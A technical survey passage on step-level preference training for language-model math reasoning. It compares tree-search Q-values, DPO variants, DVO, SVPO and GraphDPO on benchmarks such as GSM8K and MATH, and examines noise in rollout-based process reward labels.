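Cutting a solution off there is meant to find the step from which the model can't recover. Setlur and colleagues call such steps critical, and they also use the word for the correct step at the same point, which has an unusually high advantage. The choice of step at that point largely decides the outcome. At most other points, the sibling steps have similar Q-values, and the model will probably reach the same answer whichever it writes.

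Step values can also identify a bad step in a solution that reaches the correct answer. One GSM8K question asks how much more Betty needs for a $100 wallet, if she has half the money and her relatives give her $45. A solution from Setlur and colleagues' fine-tuned model states that Betty needs 100 × 2 = 200 dollars in total, then ignores this, halves 100 to get 50 and correctly answers 5. An answer checker accepts this solution, so training a model to imitate it would also teach the doubling. The estimated advantage of that step is low because the model often reaches a wrong answer after writing it. In a fuller version of their method, Setlur and colleagues also cut correct solutions off at such steps and use the fragments as dispreferred examples. This lowered test error on MATH at every training set size.

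Setlur and colleagues use a "best-of-5" policy for rollouts, which succeeds if any of five completions is right. This makes the method more sensitive to steps that ruin a solution and less sensitive to small differences between good steps. If two sibling steps have success rates of 0.5 and 0.8 for a single completion, their best-of-5 rates are 0.97 and nearly 1, so the gap shrinks from 0.3 to 0.03. If the weaker sibling's rate is 0 instead, the gap grows from 0.8 to nearly 1. They chose best-of-5 partly because estimates vary less when success rates are close to 1. For steps that rarely succeed, however, best-of-5 increases the variance. A step with a 5% success rate has a best-of-5 rate of 23%, and the variance of a single result rises from 0.05 to 0.18.

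### Where the values have to be right

The same paper gives a lower bound on the improvement in success rate, $J$, from training with estimated advantages. In simplified form,

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\gtrsim\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \log Z(s_j)\Big] - \Delta - \frac{c_0}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training questions and $c_0$ a constant. $Z(s)$ is large at prefixes where some step is much better than the rest, so solutions with many critical steps offer the most to gain. $\Delta$ is the amount by which the estimates overstate the advantages, averaged over the steps that the trained policy writes. An inflated value for a step that the new policy never uses costs nothing in this bound. An inflated value for a step that training makes common costs a lot.

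Setlur and colleagues describe how such an error can reinforce itself. If most rollouts on the training questions contain a spurious step but still reach the right answer, the step gets a high advantage. Training then makes the step more common, and its advantage is even higher in the next set of rollouts. The model keeps using the step on new questions, where it fails.

They demonstrated a related problem on a toy task, finding the path from the center of a star-shaped graph to a given end node. Only the first node after the center is hard to predict, because the model can copy the rest from the input. Here they could draw pairs exactly as the theorem requires. Step-level DPO sharply reduced the test error when it started from a model that had not finished supervised training, or from one stopped at the best validation loss. When it started from an overtrained model, it did no better than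 further supervised training. The overtrained model had memorized the first node for its training graphs, so its rollouts nearly always succeeded and the advantages no longer distinguished the hard choice from the easy ones. Accurate success rates on the training questions are therefore not enough if the policy answers those questions from memory.

### What a pair leaves out

In the earlier example, A, B and C had Q-values of 0.62, 0.70 and −0.10. The pair "B over C" doesn't record the 0.80 gap between B and C, and training on that pair alone doesn't directly affect whether the policy prefers A to B or A to C.

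The policy also can't learn from sibling pairs whether one prefix is more promising than another, because adding the same amount to the reward of every candidate next step after a prefix leaves the loss unchanged. A policy that writes one solution from left to right doesn't need this comparison at any single choice, since all its options follow the same prefix. But the loss still provides no way to identify which choices deserve the most attention.

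SVPO's beam search works less well when the value head is trained only on pairs, because the head then has no common scale for steps after different prefixes. When Chen and colleagues trained the head this way, without fitting it to the Q-values, keeping three partial solutions instead of one lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 83.8% to 82.1%. With the full training, the same change raised accuracy from 85.9% to 86.5%.

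### Fitting the policy to the values

Direct Value Optimization (DVO) replaces the pair with a numerical target for each step. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Value Optimization*, start from a result in reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping choices varied. There, the log-probabilities of the best policy correspond to its Q-values minus the value of the prefix. They therefore treat the policy itself as a model of the Q-values and train it with a squared error:

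$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DVO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac12\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} - \big(r(s,a) + \hat V(s') - \hat V(s)\big)\right)^{2}\right].$$

Here $s'$ is the prefix after the step, and the hats mark estimates from the tree. The inner bracket is the step's estimated advantage. If the policy could meet every target, it would satisfy $\pi_\theta = \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\hat A/\beta}$, which is the optimum from the advantage-weighted argument without the factor $Z(s)$.

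Because of the missing factor, the policy sometimes can't meet the targets. The visit-weighted value of the example prefix is 0.53, so the targets for A, B and C are 0.09, 0.17 and −0.63. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the policy would have to make B 5.4 times as likely as the reference does. If the reference gave B a probability of one third, the policy would have to give it a probability of 1.8, which is impossible. The derivation avoids this by using a "soft" value for the prefix, a kind of average that gives more weight to the best steps, but the tree supplies an ordinary weighted average. When the policy can't meet all the targets, least-squares training produces a compromise between them.

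Zhang, Cui and colleagues trained three models for three rounds, with 10,000 questions per round. They ran the search for up to 80 iterations per question and took four correct and four incorrect solutions from each tree. They needed only final answers, not reference solutions. Results were generally better with more than 40 search iterations, since the method depends on the accuracy of the values, not just their order.

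A second approach weights the likelihood of each step by a score. In Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reasoning through Process Supervision with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, the score of a step combines its visits with its result relative to its siblings:

$$r_k = \alpha\,N_k\left(\bar Q_k - \frac{\sum_m N_m\bar Q_m}{\sum_m N_m}\right).$$

$N_k$ is the visit count of step $k$, $\bar Q_k$ its average reward, and $\alpha$ a scaling constant. The loss is

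$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[r_k\log\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s)\right] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{old}}\right),$$

where the last term penalizes distance from the policy of the previous round. With $\alpha$ at 1, A scores 1.06, B scores 0.84 and C scores −1.90. A gets a stronger push than B despite its lower average, because more visits stand behind it. The scores of a group of siblings always add up to zero.

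Negative scores make this loss less stable than it may seem. For C, the first term keeps falling as the step's probability approaches zero, and this form of penalty stays finite there. DPO's gradient shrinks as the policy learns a pair, whereas the weight on C stays at −1.90 for the whole round. Li and colleagues report that accuracy stopped rising after only about 2,000 questions from each dataset, and that further training lowered it. They don't settle on a cause, but runaway penalties on low-scoring steps are one possible explanation.

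Both groups compared their loss with step-level DPO. The figures are accuracies in percent, and those for score-weighted likelihood and its DPO baseline are from the best round.

| New loss | Model | GSM8K: before | Step-level DPO | New loss | MATH: before | Step-level DPO | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVO | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 81.4 | 82.0 | 85.2 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 47.6 |
| DVO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.6 | 76.6 | 80.6 | 22.5 | 23.3 | 26.5 |
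| DVO | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 85.4 | 87.7 | 90.7 | 34.9 | 36.7 | 40.3 |
| Score-weighted | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 80.8 | 82.6 | 85.8 | 47.1 | 48.5 | 51.9 |
| Score-weighted | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 78.8 | 80.7 | 82.0 | 41.2 | 41.5 | 44.6 |

The new loss does better in every comparison, by 1.3 to 4.0 points. This supports the view that pairs discard useful information, but there are reasons to doubt the baselines. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, step-level DPO did worse than imitating the model's own correct solutions in three of the four cases, so their version may have been weak. Zhang, Cui and colleagues gave all methods the same trees only in the first round, so part of DVO's lead may come from later rounds. The lead was also much smaller on commonsense and science questions, where step-level DPO was ahead on one of four test sets, with 82.0% against 81.7%.

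### Learning from an ordering

GraphDPO keeps the middle-ranked candidates without using numerical values. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, apply it to whole answers. They sample several answers to a question and sort them into levels, such as right and wrong, or the share of tests that a program passes. Let $s_i = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)\big)$ be the score of answer $i$, and $W(i)$ the set of answers on lower levels. The loss for answer $i$ is

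$$\ell_i = -s_i + \log\Big(e^{s_i} + \sum_{k\in W(i)} e^{s_k}\Big),$$

and the total is the average over all answers that beat at least one other. This treats each answer as the correct choice from a set made up of itself and everything below it. Answers on the same level are never compared. With two answers on different levels, the loss is identical to DPO's.

The same loss could be used on sibling steps. If B ranks above A and A above C, the initial push on their scores is +0.33 for B, +0.08 for A and −0.42 for C. DPO on B and C alone gives +0.5 for B, 0 for A and −0.5 for C. If A and B count as tied, their scores rise by the same amount and C's falls. The loss still doesn't use the size of the Q gap. Liu and colleagues suggest weights for uncertain comparisons but did not test them.

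The GraphDPO experiments trained two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on fresh samples from the current policy, with eight answers per question. DPO used only the best and worst of the eight. Without reference solutions, GraphDPO scored 92.4% on GSM8K against 87.1% for DPO, 87.4% against 82.7% on a 500-question subset of MATH, and 72.9% against 68.4% on the programming benchmark APPS.

Middle ranks can't explain the first two gains, since mathematical answers were only right or wrong. Using more of the samples seems to matter more. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 88.8% with two answers per question to 92.0% with four, and then hardly changed. Even on APPS, the untrained model's answers fell into three or more levels on only 17.8% of questions. A search tree would be a better test of how much middle ranks help, because almost every sibling has a different Q-value, but it would need a rule for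 when two noisy values count as a tie.

### When the preferred step becomes less likely too

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the two steps' probabilities. Doubling the probability of the preferred step and halving that of its sibling multiplies this ratio by 4. Halving the first and dividing the second by 8 also multiplies it by 4, so the loss is the same. In the second case, both steps become less likely, and the probability they lose goes to other steps, which may not be in any pair.

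Zhang, Cui and colleagues found that during DPO on whole solutions, the log-ratios of preferred solutions fell while the gap to the dispreferred solutions widened. Earlier studies, including *Smaug* by Pal and colleagues (2024), had reported the same pattern. Under DVO, the log-ratios of the preferred solutions rose.

The gradient shows how a loss that pushes the preferred step up can bring it down. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two steps' log-probabilities. After one small step of plain gradient descent, the log-probability of the preferred step changes in proportion to

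$$\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l .$$

The probability of the preferred step falls if $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, which requires the gradients to point in similar directions and $g_l$ to be the longer of the two. Suppose $g_w$ has length 1 and $g_l$ has length 2. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.2, the change is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the preferred step becomes more likely. If the cosine is 0.8, the change is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, and the preferred step becomes less likely.

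Siblings with nearly the same wording are likely to have similar gradients, so the danger should be greater for them. In the egg example, the shared opening cancels out, and at the number the loss directly favors "12" over "14". The problem can come from the words after the number, which are the same in both steps. Training pushes their probability up after "12" and down after "14", and the downward push may be stronger, particularly if the policy already gave the dispreferred step a lower probability. The effect is limited, though, because gradients that are almost identical nearly cancel and change little, and because a short step has fewer words after the point of difference than a whole solution does.

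There is little direct evidence at the level of steps. Setlur and colleagues found that DPO on whole solutions worked somewhat better when they paired right and wrong solutions that differed as much as possible in wording, which suggests that shared wording is harmful. But they measured test error, not the probability of the preferred text. Their step-level pairs did better still, but the steps in those pairs were not siblings.

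The preferred step's probability can fall without harm if that step was only the best of a poor group, or if the policy moves to another wording of the same idea. The fall is harmful when the probability goes to steps that the search never evaluated. DVO guards against this by giving each step its own target. GraphDPO's ranking loss doesn't, because lowering every score by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. The extra term in SVPO doesn't either, because it controls only the gap between two steps.

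## How much better do models get when pairs compare steps instead of whole solutions?

Models usually gain a point or two when pairs compare steps instead of whole solutions, and sometimes gain nothing. In the 2024 experiments on models with seven or eight billion parameters, preference training of either kind usually improved the policy, and switching from whole solutions to steps added a smaller gain that varied from test to test. A clean comparison would give both methods the same starting model, questions, sampling budget, number of pairs and access to answers, and would pick the reported checkpoint the same way. The published comparisons control only some of these factors.

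### Equal sampling budgets

Xie and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison. They started from a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on about 540,000 mathematics and coding problems, then trained one copy on step pairs from search trees and another on pairs of whole solutions. The whole-solution run used comparable compute but sampled complete answers instead of building a search tree, and it ranked them with the same kind of answer check and self-evaluation. Both runs collected new data as the policy changed. The scores are accuracies in percent, from runs that did not use reference solutions in the search.

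| Test | Before | Whole-solution pairs | Step pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.9 | 79.7 | 80.7 | +1.0 |
| MATH | 28.9 | 32.9 | 32.2 | −0.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 60.6 | 75.3 | 76.4 | +1.1 |
| AI2 Science, middle school | 70.9 | 87.3 | 88.2 | +0.9 |
| SciQ (science, not used in training) | 80.8 | 87.6 | 88.5 | +0.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 54.1 | 63.1 | 74.8 | +11.7 |

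Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. GSM8K's standard test set has 1,319 questions, so a lead of one point is about 13 questions, and each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points. A one-point lead could also depend on when each run stopped, because accuracy on the ARC-Challenge validation questions rose and dipped repeatedly during training.

The paper's headline figures are higher, at 81.8% on GSM8K and 34.7% on MATH, because those runs added reference solutions to the tree. This raised accuracy by 1.1 points on GSM8K and 2.5 on MATH. The whole-solution scores in the table come from runs without reference solutions, so comparing them with the headline figures would overstate the benefit of step pairs.

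CommonsenseQA is the exception, because step pairs beat whole-solution pairs there by far too much for the gap to be noise. Step pairs from trees built once by the initial policy, without refreshing, also beat whole-solution pairs, with 68.5%. But Mistral-7B reached 79.3% when Xie and colleagues trained it to give the answer without any reasoning, so written reasoning may have been the wrong approach for this test. They suspect that the model lacked some of the necessary knowledge, and that longer reasoning gave it more chances to go wrong. In one of their examples, from a similar test, the question was what will increase in the atmosphere as the rain forest disappears. The model correctly answered "carbon" before preference training. Afterwards it reasoned that more carbon would make plants grow and that the plants would release oxygen, so it answered "oxygen".

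### How much of SVPO's lead comes from the pairs?

Chen and colleagues found a larger advantage for comparing steps, but their method, SVPO, also changes the loss. They trained DeepSeekMath-Base-7B in four ways and tested the policy without using the value head to guide its answers. Two of the test sets came from outside the training questions: GaoKao2023, which combines Chinese and American exam and contest problems, and OCWCourses, a set of undergraduate science and engineering problems.

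| Training | GSM8K | MATH | GaoKao2023 | OCWCourses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 77.7 | 56.9 | 43.1 | 27.5 |
| Whole-solution DPO | 78.9 | 57.1 | 45.4 | 28.3 |
| SVPO without regularization | 80.2 | 58.3 | 46.2 | 32.1 |
| Full SVPO | 81.7 | 59.5 | 47.1 | 34.2 |
| *Number of test questions* | *1,319* | *5,000* | *385* | *272* |

Full SVPO beats whole-solution DPO by 2.8, 2.4, 1.7 and 5.9 points on the four tests, but part of that lead comes from its regularization term, which ties the strength of the policy's preference to the gap that the value head predicts. Without the term, the leads shrink to 1.3, 1.2, 0.8 and 3.8 points, so on three of the tests about half the advantage comes from the term rather than from the choice of pairs. The remaining lead amounts to about ten questions on OCWCourses and three on GaoKao2023.

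The term has a weight of 0.001, so it acts mainly on pairs the policy has already learned. For a pair with a predicted value gap of 0.3, its gradient balances that of the DPO loss when $h$, the scaled log-ratio in that loss, reaches about 4.7. At that point $\sigma(h)$ is 0.99, and the policy has little left to learn from the pair. Part of SVPO's lead therefore seems to come from limiting $h$ on easy pairs, which might help whole-solution DPO as well.

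Even the run without regularization does not isolate the effect of comparing steps. It still trains the value head, which shares nearly all its weights with the policy, and some of its pairs compare a partial solution with a finished wrong one. Chen and colleagues don't report how many pairs the whole-solution run used or how much sampling produced them.

The SVPO researchers argue that step-level training helps most on hard problems that take many steps. Compared with DeepSeekMath-Instruct, which was fine-tuned on 776,000 supervised examples, SVPO scored 2.0 points lower on GSM8K but 16.2 points higher on OCWCourses. However, the SVPO researchers' own supervised model was already 9.5 points ahead of DeepSeekMath-Instruct on OCWCourses before any preference training. SVPO's lead over whole-solution DPO was also no larger on the harder MATH and GaoKao2023 benchmarks than on GSM8K.

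The pattern also changed with the base model. On Llama-3-8B, SVPO scored higher than supervised training by 5.4 points on GSM8K, 2.3 on MATH and 2.4 on GaoKao2023, but by only 0.8 on OCWCourses, or two questions. That experiment did not include a run trained on whole-solution pairs. Chen and colleagues also report higher scores for SVPO, such as 67.2% on MATH with DeepSeekMath, but these were obtained by using the value head to search among candidate steps while the model was answering, so they measure the policy and the search together.

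### Using both kinds of pair

Wang and colleagues took step pairs and whole-solution pairs from the same trees and tested several mixtures of the two. Each test started from a policy they had fine-tuned on the best path in each tree.

| Pairs used for DPO | Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 46.7 | 31.0 |
| Whole solutions | 29.7 | 52.3 | 31.6 |
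| Steps, highest Q against lowest | 31.7 | 53.9 | 31.4 |
| Whole solutions and steps, random order | 32.4 | 54.8 | 32.2 |
| Whole solutions and steps, chosen order | 36.5 | 57.3 | 33.1 |

Models trained only on step pairs, selected by the rule from MCTS-DPO, scored 2.0 and 1.6 points higher on GSM8K than models trained only on whole-solution pairs, and 0.2 points lower on MATH. Xie and colleagues had also found a small gain on GSM8K and none on MATH.

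Adding step pairs to the whole-solution pairs brought gains of 2.7, 2.5 and 0.6 points, but it also increased the amount of training data, from 59,000 pairs to 106,000 for Mistral-7B. To test whether the number of step pairs mattered, Wang and colleagues added 10,000, 30,000 and then all 47,000 to the same whole-solution pairs. Accuracy rose higher and fluctuated less with each addition. With whole-solution pairs alone, it fluctuated and fell late in training.

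No run added 47,000 more whole-solution pairs instead of step pairs, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the kind of pair from the effect of having more pairs. The late drop in accuracy does suggest that training longer on whole solutions would not have closed the gap. Step pairs may have helped partly by making training more stable, which would matter even where peak accuracy was similar.

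The choice of checkpoint complicates the comparison further. Wang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 200 training steps and reported the best one, and they don't mention using a separate validation set to choose it. With 64 pairs per update, one pass over 59,000 pairs yields four checkpoints and one pass over 106,000 yields eight, so the mixed run had more chances of a lucky high score. But picking the best checkpoint also favors an unstable run, and the whole-solution run was less stable. Wang and colleagues describe that run's improvement during training as insignificant, yet its best checkpoint was 5.6 points above the starting policy.

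The order of the pairs mattered about as much as their type. In the last row of the table, training began with pairs that had a wide reward gap and in which the policy already strongly favored the preferred side. Before the second epoch, the method ranked the pairs again with the updated policy. This ordering added 4.1, 2.5 and 0.9 points over the best result with randomly ordered pairs. On every model, the gain was at least as large as the gain from step pairs.

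### Matching eight times the data

Setlur and colleagues measured how much training data per-step pairs save. They had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems and solutions in the style of GSM8K and MATH, and trained DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-2-7B on increasing amounts of this data. They then trained the models further on per-step pairs and compared the errors. Per-step training on a given set of problems did about as well as supervised training on a set eight times as large. Training on the model's own correct solutions was equivalent to doubling the set.

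Because supervised data had slowly diminishing returns, an eight-fold saving corresponds to a moderate gain in accuracy. With $D$ synthetic problems, the error rate fell roughly in proportion to $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH. Eight times the data would therefore multiply the error by

$$8^{-0.15} \approx 0.73 \quad\text{on GSM8K}, \qquad 8^{-0.05} \approx 0.90 \quad\text{on MATH}.$$

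A model that got half of the MATH problems wrong would still get 45% of them wrong.

Per-step training needs fewer problems and solutions from stronger models, but it uses a great deal of computation. If each of the eight wrong solutions to a problem has six steps, generating five completions after every step means 240 completions for that problem. The OpenAI credits for the synthetic data cost about $3,000. Setlur and colleagues estimate that repeating all their experiments would take roughly 1,000 hours on machines with eight H100 GPUs.

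Their baseline for the eight-fold figure was supervised training, not whole-solution preferences. They also tested standard DPO on whole solutions, but it did not improve on the supervised policy, and adjusting $\beta$ did not fully prevent it from making the policy worse. Xie et al., Chen et al. and Wang et al. all got some improvement from whole-solution DPO, so the advantage of comparing steps depends partly on how well whole-solution DPO works in a given setting.

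Setlur and colleagues compared a complete correct solution with a wrong one cut off at its worst step, so they too didn't compare sibling steps from a search tree. The main change from standard DPO is that the policy no longer learns to avoid everything that comes after the mistake. The result is good evidence that locating the mistake helps, but it doesn't test whether a tree search is the best way to locate it.

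Two further results support their explanation. Per-step training raised the average Q-value at every step of the solutions, whereas standard DPO raised it only at steps that mattered little. In another experiment, they inserted misleading steps into correct solutions sampled from the supervised policy. A model trained on the altered solutions did worse than that policy, and per-step training then improved the model's accuracy by more than 6%.

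### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Some later experiments compare whole-solution training with Step-DPO, a 2024 method that finds a wrong step in a solution and samples a correct continuation to replace it. Step-DPO doesn't use a search tree, so these experiments test the value of step pairs in general. In *MDPO* (2025), Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 54.2% on MATH before this training, 54.6% after whole-solution DPO and 55.1% after Step-DPO. On GSM-HARD, a more difficult variant of GSM8K, the corresponding scores were 42.1%, 42.6% and 42.9%. The gain from Step-DPO was roughly twice the gain from whole-solution DPO, but still less than one point on each benchmark. In a separate test on GSM8K, adding step pairs to two other kinds of pair raised accuracy from 83.2% to 83.4%.

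*Step-KTO* (2025) labels individual steps and the final answer as good or bad instead of forming pairs. After one round of this training, an eight-billion-parameter model scored 59.4% on a 500-question subset of MATH. With Step-DPO it scored 56.8%, even though a much stronger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, located the errors. Like the mixed pairs of Wang and colleagues, this result suggests that judging the whole solution remains useful alongside judging steps.

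Step-KTO's advantage over whole-solution preferences took longer to appear. On two sets of competition problems, AMC23 and AIME24, it gained less in the first round than IRPO (iterative reasoning preference optimization), which pairs whole solutions. After three rounds, Step-KTO had the best score on AMC23, 47.5%, and shared the best score on AIME24, 16.7%. The tests have only 40 and 30 problems, so these scores correspond to 19 and 5 correct answers.

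*Learning How to Cube* (2026) applies tree-based pairs outside school mathematics, to Boolean satisfiability, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. It trains Qwen3-4B to choose how to split a hard formula into easier ones. The training pairs contrast the highest- and lowest-scoring choices in search trees for 60 formulas, with reasoning added from a teacher model. The model scored 41.8 out of 100 on average after DPO alone, and 47.4 when supervised training came before DPO. This difference shows the effect of the supervised stage, not how much step pairs improve on whole-solution pairs.

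The models in these experiments, like those of 2024, had between four and eight billion parameters. The results don't show how much step pairs would improve a far stronger policy, which makes fewer mistakes on such problems and may recover from a larger share of them.

### Agents that act step by step

For an agent in a simulated house or an online shop, a step is an action, such as opening a drawer or clicking on a product. The environment responds to each action, and there are fewer sensible actions than ways to write a line of reasoning. In *MCTS-EP*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained such agents in three stages. They fine-tuned a model on expert demonstrations, fine-tuned it again on successful attempts found by tree search, and then applied DPO to pairs of alternative actions ranked by Q-value. They repeated the search and the last two stages as the policy improved.

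The DPO stage had different effects in the two environments:

| Training | Household tasks from images: success rate | Household tasks: average actions | WebShop: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without DPO | 0.87 | 11.8 | 0.68 |
| Full method | 0.87 | 9.9 | 0.81 |

The household tasks came from the ALFWorld benchmark, and the agent was Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, which reads images as well as text. Training on action pairs made the agent faster but didn't make it succeed more often. Xu and colleagues attribute the speedup to better common sense about where to look for objects. The reward may also explain it, because the search discounts later rewards. When two actions both lead to success, the one with the shorter route gets the higher Q-value, so these pairs teach the agent to finish sooner, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

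In WebShop, where an agent has to find and buy a product that matches a request, DPO on action pairs raised the average reward over 200 test episodes by 0.13. This is one of the larger effects in the literature on step pairs, but the comparison was with a run that had no preference training, so whole-trajectory pairs might have produced some of the same gain.

Xu and colleagues list two earlier WebShop results that are closer to such a comparison, both for Llama-3-8B. ETO, which applies DPO to pairs of whole trajectories, scored 0.66. IPR, which adds step-level rewards and preferences but doesn't use MCTS to find its pairs, scored 0.72. MCTS-EP's score of 0.81 doesn't isolate what the tree search adds, because the method also includes further fine-tuning on successful attempts and repeated rounds of search. The search used fairly little compute, with three candidate actions per prefix, three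 simulations and a maximum depth of ten. In ALFWorld it took four minutes per task on two A100 GPUs and produced 28 preference pairs.

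## Why are the tree's value estimates wrong?

The labels on step pairs come from estimated values, which contain both random error and bias. The random error comes from small samples, so more rollouts reduce it. They don't remove the bias, which comes from how the completer and the search work.

### What a value is supposed to measure

A value can represent the chance that a particular completer will reach the right answer from a prefix, or it can be used to judge whether the latest step is correct given the steps before it. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, a study from Alibaba's Qwen team. They use "value model" for a model that predicts future success and "process reward model" (PRM) for one that judges whether each step is correct.

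Suppose the problem is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100. One candidate step groups the numbers into 50 pairs that each add up to 101. Another starts adding them one at a time. Both steps are sound, but a model that sometimes makes addition mistakes will reach the correct answer far more often after the first. A low value for the second step accurately predicts the model's chance of success but is wrong as a judgment of whether the step is sound.

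For MCTS-DPO and SVPO, a forecast of whether the policy will reach the correct answer is arguably the right target, because the same policy generates the rollouts and must finish its own solutions. The soundness of each step still matters for questions outside the training set, where the policy may not recover from a faulty step as it does on familiar problems.

### Too few rollouts

If the completer succeeds from a prefix with probability $p$ and writes $k$ independent rollouts, the share of successes has a standard error of

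$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}} .$$

When the true success rate $p$ is 0.5, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.18 with 8 rollouts and 0.09 with 32, so halving the error takes four times the computation. Using rewards of 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 doubles both figures. If two siblings have eight rollouts each, the difference between their estimated success rates has a standard error of 0.25, so the worse sibling can easily get the higher estimate even when the true gap is 0.2.

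Many steps in a tree get fewer than eight visits. In the MCTS-DPO searches, each first step received about one visit on average, and a single rollout at $p = 0.5$ has a standard error of 0.5. Visits are also not independent draws, because the search uses earlier results to decide where to go next.

The formula requires the true success rate, and substituting the observed rate makes the error look too small when that rate is near 0% or 100%. With zero successes in eight rollouts, the formula would give an error of zero. But a step with a true success rate of 20% fails eight times in a row 17% of the time, and a step with a rate of 5% does so 66% of the time.

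Labelling rules that depend on whether any rollout succeeds can reject correct steps. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses such a rule in OmegaPRM, a tree search that looks for the first error in a solution. The search samples eight rollouts from a prefix and treats the prefix as correct if at least one reaches the right answer. A sound but difficult step will often fail this test by chance.

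### Completers that are too weak or too strong

A weak completer can fail to solve the rest of the problem even from a sound prefix, in which case the value underestimates the step. A strong completer can correct a faulty step later in the solution, which makes the value overestimate that step. These are errors only if the value is supposed to measure soundness, or if the completer is a different model from the policy in training.

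In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured where these errors occur using ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which human annotators marked the first wrong step or found no error. The completers were Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Each wrote eight rollouts per step, and the error was estimated to be at the first step from which all eight failed. An estimate earlier than the human mark means the completer failed from a correct prefix, while a later one means it still reached the right answer after the first mistake.

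Each completer also answered every question 16 times from scratch. Ding and colleagues call the share of correct answers the model's "self-confidence", although it measures how often the model succeeds rather than how confident it is. Underestimation occurred mainly on questions with a low success rate. Overestimation depended on the model. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was most common on questions the model usually solved, which fits the idea that a capable model repairs mistakes. With Llama-3.1-8B, it was spread more evenly across success rates.

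The labels were most reliable on questions with a high success rate. When the rate was at least 0.75, a solution that passed the rollout test was less likely to contain a hidden error. When the test found an error but misplaced it, the estimated location was usually close to the true one, and more often too late than too early. The estimate may be late because a completer can repair the first mistake and then fail after a second one.

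Ding and colleagues classed 56.2% of the labels from Llama-3.1-8B and 51.8% of those from the larger Qwen model as noisy. Their test used ProcessBench, which includes olympiad problems, so a training set of easier questions would probably have fewer wrong labels. The test also used plain rollouts along finished solutions, not Q-values from a search tree.

### Dividing by the completer's success rate

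Ding and colleagues correct for the completer's ability by comparing its success after a step with its success from the bare question. If $c$ is the success rate after the step and $SC$ the success rate on the question, the corrected score is

$$\hat c = \min\!\left(\frac{c}{SC},\,1\right).$$

Suppose a completer solves a question 40% of the time. If it succeeds 30% of the time after one step and 50% of the time after another, the first of these steps scores 0.75 and the second scores 1. A stronger model that solves the question 80% of the time, and succeeds 60% of the time after the first of these steps, would also give that step 0.75. This scoring is meant to make labels from different completers comparable, but it works exactly only if a step changes every completer's success rate by the same factor.

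The correction can't reverse the order of two sibling steps, because they belong to the same question and the method divides both of their success rates by the same number. It can make different scores tie at 1, or move the gap between them above or below a fixed margin. A rate of zero stays at zero, so a sound step from which the completer always fails still gets the lowest possible score.

The success rate on the question is itself an estimate. With 16 attempts and a true rate of 0.25, its standard error is 0.11, so dividing by the estimated rate can change the score a lot. Ding and colleagues used 64 or 128 attempts per question for their training data, and 128 gave better reward models than 64.

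The full SCAN procedure lowered the share of noisy labels to 19.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and 29.4% for the larger Qwen model. These figures don't show how much the division contributes, because the procedure also selects questions with high success rates and softens the labels just before an estimated error. It also didn't remove underestimation on hard problems. A reward model trained on 197,000 SCAN samples accepted only 47.8% of the fully correct solutions to olympiad questions in OlympiadBench, compared with 87.3% for a model trained on human labels.

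### Checking the rollouts for repairs

Ding and colleagues inferred self-correction from where the errors occurred. In January 2026, Xie, Xu and colleagues looked for it directly in the rollouts. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, they had a language model read each successful rollout and decide whether a later step explicitly revised or rejected the step being tested. If so, they counted the rollout as a failure for that step, even though its final answer was right.

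They compared the labels with PRM800K, a set of solutions to MATH problems with human judgments of each step. For the seven Qwen models that wrote the rollouts, the original labels agreed with the human judgments on 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. Using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge repairs raised agreement to 66.7% to 69.3%. The gain was 3.6 to 7.2 percentage points for the three general-purpose models but only 1.4 to 2.8 for the four specialized in mathematics. Hidden repairs therefore seem to be a source of error, but about three labels in ten still disagreed with the human judgments. Some of that disagreement must come from other causes or from repairs the judge missed.

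In one example, the problem is to find the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. A solution correctly factors 10,101 as 3 × 7 × 481, but then treats 481 as prime and answers 484. Since 481 is 13 × 37, the right answer is 40. A completer that rechecks 481 can still reach 40, and that success would count in favor of the false claim that 481 is prime. A reward model trained on the original rollout labels scored the claim 88.9 out of 100, while one trained on the corrected labels scored it 42.6.

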